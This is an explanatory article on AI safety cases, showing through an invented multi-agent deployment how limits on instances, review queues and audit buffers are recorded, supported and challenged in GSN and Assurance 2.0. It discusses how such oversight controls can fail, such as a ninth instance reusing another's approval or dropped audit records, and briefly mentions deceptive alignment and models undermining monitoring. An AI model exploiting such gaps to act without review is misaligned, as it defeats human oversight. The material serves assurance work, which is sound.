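# Resource bounds in AI safety cases: recording them as assumptions, supporting them and challenging them

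## Safety cases, resource bounds and a worked example

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry; the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety also adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop advanced AI, have written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research topic in 2024.

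Such a case may include a mathematical proof about a verified model, which is a mathematical description of the system. The model is usually finite, with a limited number of agent instances, queue entries and buffer records. A resource bound is the largest number of any of these assumed in an argument. The proof does not ensure that the running system stays within that bound. Somebody has to check whether it does, and record in the safety case either why they think so or that they do not know.

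### The parts of a safety case

The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry ends with the words "for a given application in a given operating environment". This matters for resource bounds because the number of agent copies per reviewer is part of the operating environment. A safety argument for eight copies of an agent and one reviewer therefore doesn't automatically cover eighty copies with the same reviewer.

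*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "No agent can pay an invoice that nobody has reviewed" is a claim. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test log, a measurement or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim.

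Writers of safety cases can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for AI safety cases that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. The reader must guess why the test results should support that claim. The same gap occurs with resource bounds. A screenshot of a settings page that reads "maximum: 8" is evidence about the setting, but concluding that no more than eight agents ever run requires an argument, which may be wrong.

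An assumption is a statement that an argument relies on but does not support. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, calls an assumption an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The author of the case knows that the support is missing and tells the reader so. The standard's example is an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard, which assumes that they have identified all the credible ones. If the assumption is false, the argument no longer supports its claim, however good the rest of the reasoning is.

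Assumptions also go out of date. Engineers in the older safety industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service, and Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI literature for concentrating on the moment of deployment. Lee and colleagues add that an application often depends on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, a problem that is worse with AI. An assumption about the number of running agents can similarly be true on the day of the review and false a month later, because somebody raised a limit to deal with a busy week.

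### Instances, queues and buffers

An instance is one running copy of an AI agent. Operators run several so that many tasks can proceed at once, and software often decides how many. Google Cloud's hosting service for agents starts more instances when traffic rises. Google Cloud's *Optimize and scale Agent Runtime performance* describes a trial with 300 simultaneous requests to an agent that had ten instances ready. The median response took about 4 seconds and the slowest took 60, because requests waited in line while the service was still adding capacity. The number of instances can therefore rise just when queues are longest, and it can become large. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, part of the manual for its coding tool Claude Code, gives the scale of one such workflow as dozens to hundreds of agents per run.

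A queue holds work that is waiting to be started. In an agent deployment, this may be a proposed action that needs approval. Salesforce's *Building a Distributed Persistent Queue That Scaled AI Workloads 5x* describes a sales system in which some customers want a person to check each AI-written email before it goes out. Emails awaiting approval can pile up, and they compete with those from the fully autonomous agents for sending capacity.

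A buffer temporarily holds data on its way somewhere else, typically records that a system has produced but not yet stored. Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines, logs who did what in the cluster as audit events. When it sends these events to an outside service, it first collects them in a buffer, which holds 10,000 events by default according to Kubernetes' *Auditing* page. If events arrive faster than they can be sent and the buffer fills, Kubernetes drops events.

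The overflow policy of a queue or buffer determines what happens when it is full: refuse, wait, drop, or let the request through. Kubernetes administrators can avoid dropping audit events by choosing a mode without the buffer, in which the server delays each response until it has processed the event. In a stricter variant, the request fails if the server cannot log its arrival. Depending on this setting, Kubernetes can lose audit records, slow down or reject requests.

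The safe policy for a full queue depends on what the queue holds. In a review queue, refusing the next request or making the agent wait causes delay, but no action goes out unreviewed. Dropping the request is no worse, provided that the lack of an answer counts as a refusal. Letting the action through without a review defeats the queue's purpose. The ranking changes for audit records, because dropping one causes no delay but the loss may go unnoticed until an investigator needs the record.

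### The worked example

The deployment described here is invented. No company runs it, and its numbers are round ones that keep the sums easy.

An operator runs several instances of one AI agent. Most of their actions are harmless, but some are high-impact, meaning that they pay out money, delete data or change a live system. The rule is that an agent may take a high-impact action only after the record shows a review of that action. Real systems need rules of this form. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the typical obligation on an agent is that an irreversible action on an object requires prior approval for that object.

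The agent sends a request to the review queue. The reviewer, which may be a program or a team of people, takes requests from the queue and decides on each. The decision passes through an audit buffer into the permanent log, along with everything else the agents record about their work. A gateway checks for the recorded review and only then releases the action.

The operator has a proof that the rule holds in a finite model of this arrangement. The proof depends on three assumptions, A1 to A3, each with its own resource bound. The rates in the last column describe the running system.

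| Part | What the proof assumes | Rates in the running system |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | A1: at most 8 run at any time | Each may send a burst of 4 review requests, then 0.1 per second |
| Review queue | A2: it holds at most 64 requests | The reviewer handles 1 request per second after a delay of at most 20 seconds |
| Audit buffer | A3: it has room for 10,000 records and never overflows | Each instance writes 50 records per second |

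A single instance therefore sends at most 10 requests in any one minute, 4 in the burst and 6 more at the slower rate. The reviewer may take up to 20 seconds to start, then clears one request a second while there is work. Eight instances together write 400 audit records a second, which would fill the buffer in 25 seconds if nothing were removed. The starting numbers don't include how fast the log removes records from the buffer, and without that rate nobody can tell whether A3 is true.

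The rates play no part in the proof. They matter when somebody asks whether A2 and A3 hold in practice.

A3 is included because the rule concerns what is on record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that the test collections researchers share for agent security mostly lack approvals and timestamps. On such data, a monitor built to check for prior approval can do little more than flag risky types of action. A buffer that drops records would leave similar gaps in the operator's own log.

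### Where the number 8 comes from

In this example the number 8 could appear in four places, and people confuse them because the number is the same in each.

A resource bound may be a number that a modeller chose to keep the model small. A program that checks every possible state of a model has more states to check with each added agent or queue place, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, names this growth as a common limitation of the method. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write coordination protocols for teams of 3 to 7 agents, then checked each protocol exhaustively. By default they allowed at most 3 messages in any channel between two agents, which they say keeps the search manageable. When the check ran out of time on some of the hardest tasks, the remedy was to lower the bound further or simplify how the model handled retries.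 These are sensible ways to limit the computation, but they are not evidence of how many messages will wait in a real channel.

A resource bound may be an assumption about the running system. "The model has at most 8 instances" is true because the modeller built it that way, but "at most 8 instances ever run in the deployment" is a statement about machines and can be false. A1 is a statement of the second kind. Copying the 8 from the model into the safety case's list of assumptions usefully makes the dependence visible, but it doesn't make A1 any more likely to be true.

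It may be a configured limit, a setting that makes the infrastructure refuse anything above a given number. Google Cloud's *Deploy an agent* describes one called `max_instances`, which accepts values from 1 to 1,000 and defaults to 100. An operator who kept the default would have a configured limit of 100 and a resource bound of 8. Changing the setting to 8 may not enforce the bound, because each container on this service runs nine agent processes in parallel, according to Google Cloud's advice on scaling. If the setting counts each container as one instance, a limit of 8 permits 72 running copies of the agent, which the proof would count as 72 instances.

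Or it may be a limit that somebody has shown to be enforced. Finding the setting is not enough to show this, because a limit can be switched off for part of the traffic. Claude Code, for example, limits how many subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) may run at once in a session. Anthropic notes that in ultracode mode, the tool does not enforce this limit for subagents that Claude starts directly.

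Even a strictly enforced cap can fail to limit the total number of programs running. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* page describes a cap on the number of pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, within one namespace, a named division of the cluster. Kubernetes rejects any request that would exceed the cap and returns an error, so the program does not start. But changing the quota doesn't affect existing pods, so if twelve are running when an administrator lowers the cap to eight, all twelve keep running. The cap also doesn't count pods in other namespaces. Anyone with permission to edit the quota can raise it, so the documentation recommends restricting that permission. An operator who wants to rely on such a cap for A1 has to show that it counts the right thing, covers every route by which an agent can start, and was in force before the first agent ran.

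### A ninth instance

Suppose that traffic rises on a Monday morning and the platform starts a ninth instance. The operator's theorem is that if A1, A2 and A3 all hold, then no high-impact action comes before its recorded review. The ninth instance makes A1 false. The theorem and its proof are still correct, because they only cover what follows when A1 is true, but the operator can no longer use them to conclude that the rule holds.

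An example shows how little the proof would help. Suppose the gateway keeps approvals in a table with eight rows, numbered 0 to 7, and assigns each instance to the row given by the remainder when its number is divided by eight. Instances 0 to 7 each get their own row. The ninth instance, number 8, has remainder 0, so it shares a row with instance 0 and can act on an approval that the reviewer gave to instance 0. This fault cannot occur with only eight instances. The model has no instance 8, so checking it again, however thoroughly, would never reveal the fault.

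The ninth instance might also do no harm. Many designs work the same way for any number of agents, and this could be one of them. The proof gives no evidence either way, so an operator who keeps citing it after that Monday is making an unsupported claim, even though the mathematics is still correct.

The possibility was foreseeable and should have been noted beside A1 before deployment. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call such an entry a defeater, meaning a recorded reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step in the safety case may fail.

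## Recording a resource bound as context, assumption or claim

A reviewer can challenge A1 only if it appears in the safety case. The author can write the limit of 8 instances as background to the argument, as an assumption or as a claim that needs evidence. The three can look similar, but they differ in whether anybody has to check the number.

Safety case authors mostly use one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents an argument as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) has fewer kinds of box, so the wording of the claims matters more.

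### Elements and links in GSN

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines six core elements in Version 3 of its standard. A goal is a rectangle that holds a claim. A strategy is a parallelogram that describes how smaller goals support a larger one. A solution is a circle that refers to an item of evidence. A context element gives background information or points to a document that contains it. An assumption is an oval marked A. A justification is an oval marked J that explains why the author chose a claim or strategy.

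A SupportedBy arrow may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. An InContextOf arrow may run from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The core notation permits no other links. No SupportedBy arrow can start at an assumption, so an author cannot place evidence beneath one. If the operator has tested the quota on instances but has put A1 in an oval, the test report cannot be attached to A1 as evidence.

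The operator can rewrite A1 as a goal, "At most 8 agent instances run at any time", and attach the test report as a solution. This discharges the assumption, meaning that the bound is now supported by evidence rather than assumed. If nobody has run the test yet, the author can draw a hollow diamond under the goal to mark it as undeveloped. Unlike an assumption, an undeveloped goal must be supported before the case is finished.

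Alternatively, the operator can keep the oval and add an assurance claim point, a small solid square on the InContextOf arrow that leads to the oval. Its label, such as ACP1, points to a separate confidence argument, which may be a paragraph of text, a goal in the same diagram or a goal in another part of the case. This keeps the main diagram short. The square goes on the arrow rather than the oval because Version 3 allows squares on an element only if it refers to an artefact, as solutions and contexts do. But an argument about the arrow might show only that the proof depends on a limit of 8, not that only 8 instances run. The confidence argument therefore needs a top claim that states the bound in full. For A1, replacing the oval with a goal is simpler and puts the evidence where a reviewer will look for it.

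An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element that carries it, so the author need not repeat it, but a reviewer who receives only a lower branch will not see the limit of 8 instances. The author must also decide where to attach the assumption. On the top goal, "No high-impact action comes before its recorded review", A1 makes the claim conditional on at most 8 instances running. On the strategy "Argument from the proof about the finite model", A1 qualifies only the reasoning that uses the proof. The strategy is the better place if the case also contains an argument about who may edit the permanent log, because that argument does not depend on the number of instances and should not inherit the limit.

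### Side-claims, and the step from a setting to a fact

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter form of CAE. In their later summary, Bloomfield and Rushby allow just five kinds of argument step, which they call blocks. The worked example has a use for all five:

- Concretion makes a loose claim exact. "The load stays normal" becomes "at most 8 instances run at any time".
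- Substitution derives a claim about one thing from a claim about another, for example a claim about the running system from a claim about the verified model.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, here one each for the instances, the queue and the buffer.
- Calculation works out one quantity from others, such as the longest possible queue from the rates of arrival and review.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence for it.

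A step usually also has a side-claim, a statement needed to make the reasoning valid. In the 2020 paper's example, three claims about a test procedure support the conclusion that the whole testing process is sound, and the side-claim is that nothing else could undermine the process. When the operator splits "the system stays within the model's bounds" into A1, A2 and A3, the side-claim is that the model contains no other resource bound. This may well be false. For example, a cap on messages per channel, like the one in TraceFix, would be a fourth, unlisted assumption. Writing the side-claim down gives a reviewer a reason to check the model for other bounds.

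The subclaims and the side-claim should together guarantee the parent claim. If they only make it likely, the author should label the step as inductive and give it special care. For unfinished cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side-claim that reads "something missing here", which serves much the same purpose as GSN's hollow diamond. Authors may also mark a claim as an assumption. In a finished case, every branch must end in evidence, an assumption, a reference to another completed part of the case, or a residual risk, which is a doubt that somebody knowingly accepts for a stated reason.

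Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measured claim, which states what a piece of evidence is, from a useful claim, which states the conclusion somebody wants to draw from it. For A1, "The quota is set to 8" is a measured claim and "No ninth instance can run" is a useful one. Getting from the first to the second takes a substitution step. Its side-claims are the conditions already set out for relying on a cap: that it counts the right thing, covers every route and was in force from the start. In a CAE diagram, each side-claim gets its own box, and an empty space beneath the box shows that nobody has supported it.

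The authors recommend judging evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, which comes from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. Suppose an engineer would find "8" on the settings page with probability 0.99 if no ninth instance can run. If a ninth can run, the probability might still be 0.90, because an agent that starts by another route leaves the setting unchanged. The measure is then 0.09 divided by 1.89, or about 0.05, which is close to zero and so means the evidence is weak. A log of refused attempts to start a ninth instance by every known route might have a probability of 0.95 if no ninth can run and 0.10 if one can, which gives about 0.81.

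These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough grades such as small, medium and large to numbers. Even without numbers, the comparison shows that the screenshot is weak evidence, because it would look the same in most deployments where a ninth instance can run.

### A1 to A3, written badly and well

A bad GSN version has a single context box beside the top goal that reads "Normal load". No document has that name, and the phrase can't be true or false, so a reviewer has nothing to check. Nine instances on a busy Monday might or might not be normal. The wording looks correct because a context that refers to a document should be a noun phrase. The standard requires a full sentence in an assumption or a goal, so an author who follows it would have to write something like "The load stays normal" there, and a reader could at least ask what that means.

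Graydon (2014) notes in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* that CAE has no context element. A vague bound therefore tends to end up inside a claim, such as "Under normal load, no high-impact action comes before its recorded review." This is worse than putting the bound in a context box, because a reader can easily pass over "under normal load" in the claim.

A good entry gives the number, its unit, its scope, the time window, the overflow policy and an owner. For the worked example, the operator could write:

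| | A1: instances | A2: review queue | A3: audit buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and unit | At most 8 running agent processes | At most 64 waiting review requests | Room for 10,000 log records, and no record ever finds the buffer full |
| Scope | Every process that can send an action to the gateway, on any machine, including helper agents | Every request that the reviewer has not yet taken, from any instance | Every record on its way to the permanent log, including the reviewer's decisions |
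| Time window | Every moment from the first start to final shutdown, including upgrades | Every moment while any agent runs | Every moment while any agent runs |
| At the limit | The platform refuses to start another process | The queue refuses the request, and the agent may not act | The writer waits, and no record is lost |
| Owner | Head of the platform team | Head of the review team | Head of the logging team |

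The unit matters because a limit of 8 containers could allow 72 agent processes if each container ran nine. Stating the time window rules out reading 8 as an average. It also makes clear that the limit applies during upgrades, when a platform may start new copies before stopping the old ones and so exceed 8 for a few seconds.

The owner is the person whose agreement a colleague needs before raising the limit. A real entry would give a name as well as a post. *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), on human control within AI organisations, proposes that a checkable answer needs a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The table lacks a date, so the operator should add the day the owner last confirmed the entry.

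An overflow policy can keep A2 true but not A3. A queue that refuses the 65th request keeps A2 true under any load, although the proof covers the refusal only if the model includes it. A3 is the assumption that the buffer is never full when a record arrives, so it is already false by the time a writer has to wait. Waiting limits the damage by preventing the loss of the record, but the deployment is then doing something that the model may not describe.

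In GSN, the operator could place five goals beneath the strategy "Argument from the proof about the finite model". One states that the rule holds in the model, with the proof as its solution. Another states that the running system otherwise behaves as the model describes. The remaining three state A1, A2 and A3 in the words of the table. At the first review, A1 might have a test report beneath it and A2 a calculation. A3 would have only a hollow diamond, because nobody has measured how fast the log removes records from the buffer. The operator could see from the diagram which work to do next, whereas if all three were recorded as assumptions, in ovals, they would look equally settled.

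In CAE, the same material forms a substitution step from the model to the running system. The side-claim is that the system matches the model. A decomposition splits this side-claim into matching behaviour and the three bounds. The author can mark A3 as an assumption for now.

The three entries depend on each other. The length of the queue depends on how many instances send requests, so any support for A2 will rely on A1. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar dependence with the fraction x/y, which only makes sense if another claim establishes that y is not zero. They warn that reasoning can become circular if every claim may rely on all the others, and suggest a fixed order as a compromise. Here A1 should come first. But some platforms start more instances when work piles up, so the number of instances depends on the length of the queue. On such a platform, the operator cannot support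 A1 by arguing that the queue stays short, and needs a cap that holds however long the queue is. GSN also prohibits circular arguments, in which a goal supports itself directly or through other goals.

### Whether a bound can stay as context

One can reasonably argue that a bound is only context. The number of instances is part of the operating environment, and under Version 3 a context may define or constrain the scope of a claim. The author can therefore limit the case to deployments of up to 8 instances and make no claim about larger ones. Using context is also convenient because one box applies to everything beneath it, and if the box points to a configuration document, the number only has to change in one place.

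The main objection is that readers disagree about what a context box commits the author to. Graydon finds three possible meanings for a box labelled "Control System Definition". It could be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, a label identifying which system the argument is about, or a pointer to a document for readers who want more detail. Only the first meaning gives a reviewer something to check, because the other two can't be false.

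Graydon describes how this could cause an accident. Two people review different parts of a large argument that has a list of hazards as context. One thinks the context just explains the term "hazard list" and sees no need to check that the list is complete. The other reviews a lower part of the argument that relies on the list being complete, and thinks a colleague has confirmed that it is. Neither checks, and the system goes into service with a hazard that nobody has addressed. A deployment specification that gives the number of instances as 8 could go unchecked in the same way.

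The first version of the GSN standard, from 2011, advised against using context for information meant to support a claim's validity. It gave "System has no common mode failures" as one example of a misplaced context and recommended turning it into an assumption. "At most 8 instances run" is the same sort of statement about the system.

Graydon proposes restricting context to definitions. Each has the form "X: Y", and the reader should be able to replace X with Y wherever X occurs. Any factual claim goes in a separate goal. In a reworked argument about an insulin pump, one context defines the identified hazards as those in the hazard log, and the claim that the log contains all credible hazards is a goal. The operator could likewise write a context that reads "Modelled load: at most 8 instances, 64 waiting requests and 10,000 buffered records" and a goal that reads "The deployment never exceeds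 the modelled load". "Modelled" is a better word than "normal" here because Graydon advises against defining terms whose everyday meaning may mislead, and readers could take "normal" to include a busy Monday.

This keeps most of the convenience, though Graydon accepts that authors may have to reword some elements or repeat a context. Graydon also acknowledges that there are very few published examples to test the proposal on. The case for it is still strong for A1 to A3, because these bounds are premises of the theorem. An author who leaves them as context has in effect proved a conditional statement and omitted the check that its condition holds.

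### Machine-readable forms

Diagrams are hard to search once a case grows to hundreds of boxes. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the Object Management Group, an organisation that sets software standards, gives tools a common data format for safety cases. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* explains how to translate between the two, in prose and in program code. The translation treats the ways of writing a bound differently:

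| The bound in GSN | The same bound in SACM |
|---|---|
| Context that explains something | A claim, "axiomatic" according to the prose; the code does not set this label |
| Context that points to a document | A reference to an artefact |
| Assumption | A claim with the label "assumed" |
| Undeveloped goal | A claim with the label "needsSupport" |
| Ordinary goal | A claim with the label "asserted" |

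An axiomatic claim is one that the author states as true without further argument. An operator who searches the data for the label "assumed" will find A1 if the author used an oval, but will miss it if the author used a context box, which is where the bound most needs attention. An ordinary goal also becomes "asserted" whether or not it has any evidence beneath it, so finding unsupported bounds requires following the links as well as reading the labels. SCSC gives no translation for assurance claim points, so an operator who used one for A1 has to transfer the connection to the confidence argument some other way.

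SACM elements can also carry tags, which the translation code uses to mark some elements as public. An operator could use tags to record the number, unit and owner of each bound. A program could then compare the limit of 8 in the safety case with the quota on the platform and warn the owner when they differ. It would detect an increase in the quota to 12, but not a ninth instance started by a route that the quota doesn't cover.

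OntoGSN expresses the GSN standard as an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and their relations. A safety case written this way is a graph that people can query like a database. When a ninth instance starts, the operator could query for every goal that inherits A1 to find which conclusions to suspend. But GSN stores a bound as ordinary text, so a query such as "which bounds have no owner?" would need additional fields.

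### Bounds in published AI safety cases and guidance

Published safety cases for frontier AI contain few examples of entries of this kind. The top goal in the GSN case study by Feakins and colleagues is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case study considers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the other concerns capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The text gives no numerical limit on instances, queues or buffers. A complete version would need a limit of this kind, because the controls after deployment include monitoring, which can fall behind if enough copies of a system run at once.

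Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model, with a list of assumptions about the scenario. One assumption is that the developers cannot rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, and another is that they cannot rule out that it could undermine monitoring. Both concern what the model can do, not how many copies of it run. Anthropic adds that the assumption about catastrophe does not directly affect the safety cases and is there to give the reader a sense of the model. On Graydon's account, this is background information, although it is labelled an assumption. The operator's A1 differs because the conclusion depends on it.

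*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and recognises that deployment has many types and degrees. An author who specified only the users and tasks would describe a deployment of eight copies in the same words as one of eighty.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to deployment, so a limit on deployed agents would be outside their scope.

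Several of the measures OpenAI recommends would still need resource bounds in practice. They include storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, monitoring actions live, and having an alert system that can call a person and pause a run. The Indian Express reports no figure for how many transcripts may wait for storage or how many alerts one person can handle.

The guidelines include something close to an overflow policy and an owner. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes a rule that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, which the report does not specify. Pausing is the safe choice when the people on call fall behind. According to the same report, those in charge of the training are answerable for the safety case, and several senior managers conduct a review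 in which each should be able to veto the run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, announced that the company had introduced safety cases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports from that announcement that a central control room can halt further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. This entry has a number, a unit, a scope and a starting event, which is more than most published claims offer, but it limits time, not instances, queue places or buffer records. For the operator in the worked example, a similar control would limit how long a ninth instance could keep acting after somebody noticed it, but would not prevent it from starting.

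## Recording what could make a resource bound fail

Once A1 has a number, a unit, a scope and an owner, a reviewer knows what to check. The operator also needs to record A1's defeaters, which are reasons A1 or its support may fail. A defeater can go into the safety case as soon as somebody thinks of it, before anyone knows whether it is justified.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting A1

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a Software Engineering Institute report, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) classify each defeater by what it attacks. They write a typical argument as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. They leave the list open because nobody ever knows all the exceptions.

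The claim for A1 is "At most 8 agent processes run at any time". Suppose the evidence is a test report in which the platform blocked a ninth process from starting.

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim: "Nine agent processes were running at 10:42 on Monday." If this is true, A1 is false.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: "The engineers tested a practice copy of the platform, not the live one." A1 may still be true, but the report no longer supports it.
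- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim: "The platform does not count helper agents towards the limit." The report is accurate and A1 may be true, but the report doesn't show that it is.

Any of these leaves the operator without good reason to rely on A1, but each requires different work. After the Monday count, the operator has to change the system or the bound. If the engineers tested the wrong platform, they can repeat the test on the live one. If the limit leaves out helper agents, repeating the test won't help, and the operator needs a limit that includes them.

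Other authors use the same words differently. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby apply "undercutting" to any evidence that is inadequate for its claim, including too few tests. One of their examples is a test oracle (the means of deciding whether a test has passed) that engineers had checked only against the previous version of a system. Goodenough and colleagues classify a similar doubt, that test results are not for the current system, as undermining. The guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls a challenge a rebuttal if it consists of a supported argument, and undercutting if it consists of additional facts. By that definition, a log showing nine processes on Monday undercuts A1. According to a footnote, another part of the standard uses the terms differently. Because readers may understand the label differently, the operator should name the target of each defeater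 and give the reason in a full sentence.

### Challenges in GSN

Version 3 of the GSN standard includes a dialectic extension, which lets authors draw objections and replies in the same diagram as the argument. An objection can be a goal that states a counter-claim, which needs its own support before the challenge is complete. It can also be a solution that refers directly to counter-evidence. The Challenges link, a dashed arrow with an open head, runs from the objection to its target. If the objection succeeds, the author draws a cross over the target to mark it as defeated.

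A challenge can target any element or arrow, including an assumption. If the operator has left A1 in an assumption oval, they can attach Monday's log as evidence against it. But core GSN allows no evidence beneath an assumption, so they can attach the test report in A1's favour only through a separate confidence argument or in reply to a challenge, since a challenge can itself be challenged.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that people can easily challenge evidence by mistake when the fault lies in how the argument uses it. If the platform's limit does not cover helper agents, the test report is still accurate, so the dashed arrow should point to the SupportedBy arrow between A1 and the report. A cross over the report would wrongly suggest that the engineers had tested badly. Where several goals jointly support another, the author cannot challenge their arrows separately and has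 to insert a strategy and challenge that.

In the standard's illustrative process, an objection defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the author removes the cross if a reply succeeds. The standard also allows processes in which the objection remains a doubt until somebody resolves it.

The standard also leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads. In one of its examples, a goal loses one of its three supporting goals and still stands, though with weaker support. The operator cannot reason this way about A1, because the theorem needs all three of A1, A2 and A3. The standard suggests recording the reasons for these judgements in the text that accompanies the diagram.

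### How a doubt spreads in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give fixed rules for how doubts spread. Every claim is true, false or unsupported, and a program can work out these values from the bottom of the case upwards:

- An assumption with a stated justification counts as true.
- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
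- A measured claim, such as "The quota is set to 8", is true if the evidence is present.
- A useful claim, such as "No ninth instance can run", is true if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, and otherwise unsupported.
- A parent claim is true if all its subclaims and any side-claim are true, and otherwise unsupported.
- A defeater leaves its target unsupported unless somebody has shown that the defeater is false.

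The rule on defeaters covers doubts that nobody has investigated. Even a note reading "I think there is something wrong here" leaves a claim, and everything that depends on it, unsupported.

A false subclaim leaves its parent claim unsupported, but the parent may still be true. Concluding that the rule on reviews fails because A1 fails would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

Suppose that the operator marks A1 as an assumption, justified by the quota, and that everything else in the case is true. An engineer then adds a defeater, D1: "A software update can start extra instances." The worry is the brief overlap of old and new copies during an upgrade. The values change as follows:

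| Stage | D1 | A1 | "The running system matches the model" | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has raised D1 | absent | true | true | true |
| The engineer raises D1 | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| A measured update confirms D1 | true | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| The operator fixes the updater and refutes D1 | false | true | true | true |
| The operator accepts D1 as a residual risk instead | counted as false | true | true | true |

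When the engineer raises D1, A1 becomes unsupported. A1 is part of the claim that the running system matches the model, so that claim and the top claim become unsupported too. So does A2, if its support relies on A1. The claim that the rule holds in the model stays true, because it doesn't depend on how many instances the platform really runs.

Suppose the team then watches an update and counts nine processes for a few seconds. D1 is now true, but the values above it stay the same. The team now has to change the system or the case instead of investigating the doubt.

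The operator changes the updater so that it stops an old instance before starting a new one, then runs more updates while counting processes. To clear D1, the operator has to show that it is now false, because a second defeater that only casts doubt on D1 would leave D1 unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks A1. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore provide the exact defeater, which states the opposite of its target, in this case "No software update can start extra instances." If the evidence supports this statement, D1 becomes false, and A1 and the top claim are true again. D1 stays in the case as commentary, so the next engineer with the same worry can see how the team settled it. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues' own software, Clarissa/ASCE, did not yet handle reasoning with false claims.

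The operator could instead accept D1 as a residual risk, with a written reason why its likelihood and impact are tolerable. The rules then treat D1 as false, so the top claim becomes true just as if the operator had fixed the updater. This is misleading when the bound is a premise of a proof, because there are still nine instances during an update and the theorem still doesn't apply then. The reason for accepting D1 would have to rest on something other than the theorem, such as evidence that a ninth instance cannot use another instance's approval.

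The values also depend on whether somebody has looked for faults. The paper treats every reasoning step as sound until a defeater challenges it, and favours this over a box for reviewers to tick because a defeater records why somebody disagrees. A complete case can therefore show its top claim as true even if no critic has read it, so the operator should also record who reviewed A1 and when.

### Arguing for the bound or eliminating the doubts

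Safety case authors disagree about whether to attach doubts to an argument as comments or to build the argument out of them. A positive argument for A1 starts from how the system works and concludes that at most 8 processes run. An eliminative argument starts from the opposite claim, "More than 8 agent processes can run", lists every way that could happen, and refutes each one.

Goodenough and colleagues argue that evidence should increase confidence only by eliminating a reason for doubt, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. Their example is a program with four blocks of code, each with a one in a thousand chance of containing an error that would show up on any run. Before any test, the probability that the program has no such error is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. After one successful test that runs three of the blocks, it is 0.999. The probability hardly changes, although the test has ruled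 out such errors in three of the four blocks. Goodenough and colleagues would record the change as a move from 0/4 to 3/4, the fraction of identified doubts that have been eliminated.

These counts are not percentages, and they depend on how the author divides up the problem. The same program has only two paths through it, so an author who lists paths instead of blocks would score the same test as 1/2, though one doubt remains in either case. A careful search can also lower the score. An operator who has eliminated four doubts about A1 and then finds a fifth goes from 4/4 to 4/5, while one who stops looking stays at 4/4. The authors acknowledge that their method gives likely and unlikely doubts the same weight, and in 2012 they were still working on this.

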